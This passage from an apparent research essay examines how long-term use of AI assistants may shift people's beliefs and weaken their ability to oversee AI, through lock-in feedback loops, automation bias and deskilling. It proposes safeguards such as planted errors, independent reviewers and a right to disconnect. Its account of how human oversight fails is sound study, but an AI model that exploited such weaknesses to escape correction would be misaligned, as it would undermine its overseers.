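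Other long studies measured how people feel about AI itself. Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some chatbots had access to earlier conversations, some had a user profile from a survey, and some had no information about the user. How close people felt to the chatbot and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on what information it had about them. Asking it for advice could also affect how willing they were to ask other people. The researchers describe an earlier trial in which access to past chats had no effect on users' social or emotional health but made them more likely to see the AI as a friend.

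In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their feelings with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a person the next time. This resembles Ruth's growing preference for messages over visits. But people made the choice right afterwards, so the experience may simply have been fresh in their minds.

### Models that learn from people who have learned from models

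All of these studies treat the AI system as fixed. In practice, companies keep training new models on what people write and how they rate answers, and some of those people have already picked up ideas from earlier models. If a model makes an opinion slightly more popular, that opinion will appear more often in the next model's training data, and the next model may repeat it to more people. Glickman and Sharot describe their result as a feedback loop, but they ran each step only once and never retrained the program on data from people it had influenced.

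In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that the feedback loop between people and AI systems will eventually lock a whole population into false beliefs. They support this with a mathematical model, simulations and records of real AI use.

In the model, an AI system and several people try to estimate an unknown quantity. At each step, everyone makes a new, imprecise observation. The people tell the AI what they now believe, and it combines their beliefs and reports the result to them. They treat its report as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they told it. They therefore count their own evidence twice, tell the AI about their increased confidence, and count the same evidence again when it next reports to them.

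Suppose *N* − 1 people use the AI. Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much weight as their own and 0 means none. Each trip round the loop multiplies the influence of old evidence by (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain never to settle on the truth if:

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

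For example, if there are 100 people, the AI gives each of them a weight of 0.1, and they give it a weight of 0.2, the product of these numbers is 2. The influence of a piece of evidence then doubles on every trip, and after ten trips it is 1,024 times what it was. The influence of later observations also doubles, but it always stays smaller than that of the earliest ones, so everyone becomes very confident in whatever the first few observations suggested. If people give the AI a weight of only 0.05, the product is 0.5. The influence of a piece of evidence then halves on every trip, and the group eventually finds the truth.

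How easily lock-in occurs depends on how the AI combines beliefs. In the example, lock-in is easy to trigger because the AI adds up evidence from 100 people as if they were independent. If it averaged their beliefs instead, λ₁ would be 1/100 and the condition would reduce to λ₂ > 1, so lock-in would require people to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each member of a large group less weight, and that fact-checking and knowledge that AI systems don't get from people would work against lock-in. The model also concerns questions with a true answer, and Ruth's question about how much time her brother deserves may not have one.

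In simulations by Qiu and colleagues, 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with views on four contentious topics from Reddit, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy played an authority that read everyone's views and summarised them. The simulated people consulted it and revised their views, for 200 rounds in one run. On all four topics, their views converged near one extreme. This shows that the loop can work in ordinary language as well as in equations. But the researchers told the copies how much to trust the authority, and copies of one model may agree more readily than people do.

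Records of real use are harder to interpret. WildChat is a public collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through one website over a year. Qiu and colleagues sorted the ideas in users' messages into a tree of topics and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen ideas tended to be. They focused on ideas about morality, politics and religion.

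If models and users narrow each other's ideas, diversity should fall over time, and faster after a new version arrives. Over the whole year, it fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates when the website switched to a new version. The researchers then followed the most active 1 per cent of users to check that the change wasn't just due to new users arriving. All six measures of diversity pointed downwards, but only two results were statistically significant.

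A downturn when the version changes is some evidence that the new version caused it, because most other influences on users change gradually. But a new version might also lead people to use the website for different tasks. The data show which subjects people raised, not what they believed or valued, and someone who asks a chatbot only about tax law may still care about religion. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and want AI companies to run randomised experiments.

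Some evidence suggests people can slow the narrowing. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants repeatedly revised each other's stories. AI-only groups lost variety, while mixed groups of people and AI systems kept a better balance of creativity and variety. The paper also cites preliminary evidence that opinions became less polarised in mixed groups. This fits the model, since people who bring in their own observations and trust the AI only moderately keep the echoes from growing.

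### What no study has measured

The studies that came closest to measuring values were short, and the long ones measured something else.

| Study | What it measured | Time covered |
|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot | Perceptual and social judgments | During or just after the task |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Opinions on social issues | Just after the task |
| Cheng and colleagues | Judgments of one's own conduct, and intentions | Just after the conversation |
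| Akbulut and colleagues | Attitudes to AI and to advice | Five days |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments of particular cases | About two weeks |
| Velez and colleagues | Opinion on one policy | Eight weeks |

None of these studies compared AI users with similar people who didn't use AI, or used it differently, to test whether months or years of ordinary use change what people care about most. Nor has anyone observed the whole training loop with real people, which would mean retraining a model on data from people it had influenced and then having them use it again.

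The most important unknown is whether small effects add up over time. Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.034 standard deviations. If it were repeated every eight weeks for ten years, the total would be about 2.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past nearly everyone who originally held stronger views. If the effect levelled off, it would stay too small for anyone to notice. The study's weekly surveys showed no clear growth, but eight weeks is too short to settle the question.

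Keeping a comparison group away from AI for years would be much harder than finding enough participants, since an experiment as precise as theirs would usually detect a shift of 0.05 standard deviations. Researchers could vary the assistant instead. For example, a company could give a random half of its users the yearly reminder of their original goals that might have helped Ruth. Independent researchers could ask both halves every year what matters to them and why, and see whether the two groups' answers diverged.

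## What oversight requires and how adaptation weakens it

Even if Ruth's values stayed the same over ten years with her assistant, she could lose the ability to oversee it. She might care about her brother as much as ever and still let a hurtful letter go out because she trusts the assistant or has forgotten how to write a better one. Lost oversight is therefore a separate objection from value drift, although drift makes it worse.

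### Four conditions

To oversee a system, a person needs:

1. access to what the system does
2. the competence to judge it
3. a standard that the system has not shaped
4. the power to correct or stop it.

Suppose Ruth quarrels with her brother, and an AI assistant drafts a letter to him that explains her side well but doesn't apologise. She can correct this mistake only if she reads the letter, senses how he will take it, believes she owes him an apology, and can change the letter before it is sent.

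Oversight requires more access than seeing finished letters provides. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes oversight as auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards, and Ruth can't do any of this. Experts are losing some access too. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor frontier models are weakening.

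Under European law, regulators expect anyone who reviews an important automated decision to have the authority to overrule it and the knowledge to weigh the data, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*. But a reviewer with both could still approve whatever resembles the system's earlier decisions if those decisions have become her standard for a good one.

Each grade of integration affects the four conditions differently.

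| | Co-adaptation | Joint system | Merged agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Remains, though people may look less often | People can't easily tell which parts came from the system | The human part sees only what the whole makes available to it |
| Competence | Grows or fades, depending on who does the work | The person may be competent only with the system's help | The human part may understand more, but can't check it separately |
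| Independent standard | May move towards the system's | Forms partly during the shared work | None inside, since the whole has one set of aims |
| Power | Remains, but costs more to use as people come to depend on the system | Stopping the system means losing some of one's own ability to think | The agent would have to stop itself |

Co-adaptation doesn't have to weaken any of these. People who learn how a system fails become better overseers, but they may also pick up its standards, and the experiments on opinions suggest that people are bad at noticing this.

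People's power to correct an AI system can also weaken in practice while formally staying the same. Ruth can cancel her subscription in a minute, but she would then have to handle her own letters and investments, which she last did years ago. Across a society, people could judge AI systems well and still be unable to correct them if institutions no longer depended on people.

### Whether a part can oversee the whole

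If Ruth merged with her assistant, any oversight she kept would come from within the system she was overseeing. Such oversight might still work, because people restrain themselves every day. For example, a smoker who wants to quit might give her cigarettes to a friend who doesn't share her craving and ask him not to return them. His help lets her wish to quit overrule her craving.

This kind of self-control works as long as she still wants to quit. It fails when the craving changes the judgement she needs to resist it, so that one cigarette after dinner no longer seems to count as smoking. An AI part that could alter Ruth's standard would defeat her self-control in the same way, and the merger would have removed the friend.

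Internal auditors are also part of the firm they oversee. They can still check it because they usually report to the board instead of the managers they check, and they apply accounting rules that the firm didn't write. Outside auditors then check the accounts again. These arrangements fail when the auditor comes to depend on the firm. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. In 2000, Andersen earned more from its other work for Enron than from the audit.

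An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much this dependence matters. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) arranged for some factories to receive randomly assigned auditors, paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

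A part can therefore oversee a whole if its standard, income and power come from somewhere else. The human part of a merged agent would have none of these protections. Other people could still oversee the merged agent from outside, much as they oversee companies. However, Musk imagines everyone who wants to merge doing so, and the more people merged, the fewer outsiders would remain to oversee them.

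### A record that improves as oversight fails

An overseer's loss of independence can look like progress. Suppose an AI system assesses insurance claims and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. A reviewer checks every claim, catches 80 per cent of the errors and never objects to a correct decision. She therefore disagrees with the system on 4 per cent of claims and misses errors in 1 per cent.

The system tends to treat vague wording as a sign of fraud, and after a year of working with it, she does too. If this habit causes half of the system's errors, she now approves all of those and catches 80 per cent of the rest. She therefore misses errors in 3 per cent of all cases, up from 1 per cent. But she also disagrees with the system less often, in 2 per cent of cases instead of 4, so a manager reading the record might conclude that the system had improved.

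The system might have improved. If developers had halved its error rate and the reviewer had stayed independent, she would also disagree in 2 per cent of cases.

| Per 1,000 claims | At first | Reviewer adopts the system's standard | System improves instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the system | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Errors that slip through | 10 | 30 | 5 |

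The last two columns leave the same record of disagreement, although one lets through six times as many errors as the other. More generally, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors an independent reviewer catches, and *a* the share of errors on which she has adopted the system's standard. Then:

recorded disagreement = *ec*(1 − *a*)

errors that slip through = *e* − *ec*(1 − *a*)

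As *a* approaches 1, disagreement disappears and every error gets through.

The company could tell the two cases apart by planting errors. Software already tests airport security staff this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary luggage. Out of 100 planted errors, the independent reviewer would catch about 80 and the other about 40. But if the person who decides what counts as an error has also come to see vague wording as suspicious, they will plant only mistakes that the reviewer can still recognise, and she will pass.

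### Following wrong advice

The reviewer must also be able to spot errors by her own standard. Automation bias is the tendency to trust automated systems too much, and *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. A doctor makes an error of commission by following bad advice despite evidence against it, and an error of omission by failing to act because the system gave no prompt.

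The bias is much older than chatbots. The World Economic Forum article cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors around 55 per cent of the time when the system was wrong, even though they had the information to notice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists were right in 79.7 per cent of cases when the advice was right, and in 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent.

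*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) tested reasoning with puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

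People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was faulty. They consulted it on about half the puzzles, and when it was wrong, they followed it about four times in five. They were also more confident than people without it (77 per cent against 65), although about half of its answers were wrong.

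Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which makes it sound more foolish than it was. By their figures, people with the chatbot would do better overall than people alone as long as it was right more than about 36 per cent of the time. Most current systems are right far more often than that on such puzzles, so trusting them is usually sensible. Wharton Executive Education (2026) makes a similar point about AI that is more accurate than people. But an overseer's job is to notice when the system is wrong, and a habit of trusting it doesn't help with that.

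Pay and feedback helped people reject faulty answers. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's faulty answers, compared with 20.0 per cent among the others. They still got only 45.5 per cent of puzzles right when the chatbot was faulty, compared with 64.2 per cent when they worked alone. Feedback also requires somebody to know the right answer, which is easy for a puzzle and much harder for a letter to Ruth's brother.

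People may also stop noticing when they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice made people more willing to commit to an answer, even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for accuracy. The researchers chose questions that the AI almost always got wrong, so the result may not carry over to a more reliable system.

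Better information doesn't always correct the bias. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an explanation from the AI sometimes increases people's trust in a wrong recommendation, and people defer more when an answer is hard to check. That deference is a problem for the oversight of very capable systems, whose work will often be the hardest to check. Training has limits too, since Sánchez reports that wrong advice still misled physicians who had studied AI's weaknesses.

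Ordinary work may be less alarming than these experiments, which contain far more wrong advice than most people encounter. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which researchers could barely distinguish the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. The doctors therefore probably weren't copying the chatbot's assessments, but the comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

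### Losing a skill or never learning it

Automation bias affects people while they use a system, but over months or years they may also become worse at the work itself. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence. Four Polish centres had introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel, and they used it on some days but not others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without it.

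The 19 doctors were highly experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 examinations. Before they started using the tool, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients. After they started using it, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the patients they examined without it. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

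Lost skill may explain this, but other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as they would if luck had raised them in the first period. Even when doctors used the tool, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a smaller share than before it was introduced. Either they lost a great deal of skill in three months, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

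The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, didn't change either. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results of another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and colleagues, "a reassuring signal". Budzyń and colleagues want randomised trials, and their result is best treated as a good reason to run them.

Someone who learns a job with AI may never gain the skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* by randomly dividing 52 programmers into two equal groups. Both groups had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library they had never used, but only one had an AI assistant, which could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

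The group with the assistant scored 4.15 marks lower out of 27. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17 per cent, though 4.15 out of 27 is about 15 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill people most need to check what an AI system writes. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. The assistant did not save its users a significant amount of time.

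How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Four programmers who handed over all the coding averaged 39 per cent on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 per cent and took two and a half minutes longer. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the better learners may have been the ones who asked better questions.

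*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development (2026)* reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People took a test alone, practised with AI available on request, and then took another test alone. Those who had asked for AI help did worse on the second test. People asked for help more often when it cost less.

Data from longer periods are consistent with these results but harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite competitions. The elite users may have used AI to practise harder while others used it to avoid practice, or people who were already losing interest may have turned to AI.

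*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that none of this proves AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments can measure learning, but only in a few people over a short time. Companies' usage data cover millions of people but show only what they produced. There is fairly good evidence that people learn less when AI does the work for them, but much weaker evidence that experts lose skills they already have, such as Ruth's fluency with letters.

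### Whether AI can help people oversee AI

One reply is that AI also makes people better at judging. The strongest example is a Swedish trial of breast screening, which Sánchez reviews. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI support. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in ordinary screening, and radiologists had 44 per cent less reading to do. The final results showed no increase in false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support, so finding more cancers didn't mean missing others.

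The radiology evidence is better than anything on the other side, but the radiologists were using AI to oversee women's health, not overseeing the AI itself. Biopsies and later diagnoses, which the AI did not influence, showed who was right. Help of this kind works best when there is an independent standard to check against. Sánchez found less benefit where doctors had to weigh a whole case. In one trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74, although the model alone scored 92.

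People can also learn to understand a system by working on it, as participants in the trial by Chen and colleagues did when they rewrote a model's rules. This helps an overseer because understanding the system doesn't require agreeing with it.

Some alignment researchers want AI systems to help people judge other AI systems. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a passage that the human judges couldn't read. The judges chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without a debate. This is encouraging because the judges knew less than the models, as people overseeing advanced AI will. But anyone with the passage could check the answers, and a debate may not expose an assumption that both models share.

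The insurance example shows the limits of such help. Suppose an AI helper let the reviewer catch every error she could still recognise. The share of cases in which errors slip through would fall only from 3 to 2.5 per cent, because she would still approve the system's rejections of vaguely worded claims. Assistance can restore almost all of her ability to spot errors without changing her standard for what counts as one. A helper trained separately, on different examples, might also lead her to question that standard, but a copy of the system she is checking probably wouldn't.

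### Protecting independent judgement

The simplest safeguard is for people who don't use the system to do some of the reviewing. If the insurance company added a second reviewer who had picked up the same habit, errors would still get through in 2.6 per cent of cases, compared with 0.6 per cent if her mistakes were independent of the first reviewer's. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the company shouldn't choose or pay the independent reviewer.

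Keeping a reviewer independent is difficult. In pilot studies for their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After strict warnings, about 25 per cent still did. The researchers then switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to make sure people complied. Most employers would struggle to monitor reviewers that closely. An outsider who never used AI could still absorb its standards from colleagues, and she might know too little about how the system fails.

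Practising without the system is meant to preserve competence. The World Economic Forum article recommends formally requiring this of workers who use AI, much as pilots regularly fly without autopilot. Flying offers some evidence on what to practise. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found that their manual control had held up well, though many rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. An overseer should therefore practise finding errors as well as doing the task.

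Some forms of practice without AI may not be enough to preserve skills. In the Polish study, doctors worked without AI in nearly half of their examinations after its introduction, and their detection rate still fell. If the fall was real, alternating days with and without AI did not prevent it. Regular tests without AI would at least reveal a loss, and they are easier to enforce than months of unaided work, as programming competitions that ban AI already show.

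Neither safeguard helps much if everyone's standard has moved, so it helps to store earlier judgements. A company could ask experienced staff to decide a few hundred cases before it introduces a system, then have staff decide the same cases again each year. Ruth could similarly take ten letters from her first year and write down how she would answer each one before seeing the assistant's draft.

Experiments support a short-term version of this idea. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think first, for example by asking them to decide before they saw the advice. People liked these designs least, so companies that compete for users have little reason to adopt them. Deciding first may also stop working over time. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, even the answers people gave before seeing the program's response drifted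 towards its bias. The judgements therefore need to be made before people start using the system.

Old judgements can be wrong too, and a company that forced its staff to match them would lock in the prejudices of whoever decided the first cases. It would do better to ask staff why they now decide a case differently. If they can give a reason that doesn't depend on the system having decided it that way, they have probably learned something.

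The remaining safeguard, a right to disconnect, protects power. Here it means a right to stop using an AI system without losing one's job, records or access to essential services. Under this right, the company would have to give Ruth her letters and accounts in a form she could use elsewhere. Her employer and bank might also have to keep dealing with her if she did things herself.

Evidence from social media suggests that a break can also restore some independence. Before the 2018 American midterm elections, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid randomly selected Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users became somewhat happier, less politically polarised and less informed about the news, and many continued to use Facebook less after the payments ended. Some of their earlier use evidently reflected habit more than a considered preference. But an assistant that manages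 someone's money is harder to give up than Facebook, and people who have lost the skill to manage their money alone may benefit little from the right to stop using it.

By going a month without the assistant, Ruth would still learn something she can't learn from her ratings. She would have to write to her brother herself, or take a train to see him, and could then decide whether she wanted the assistant to take over again.
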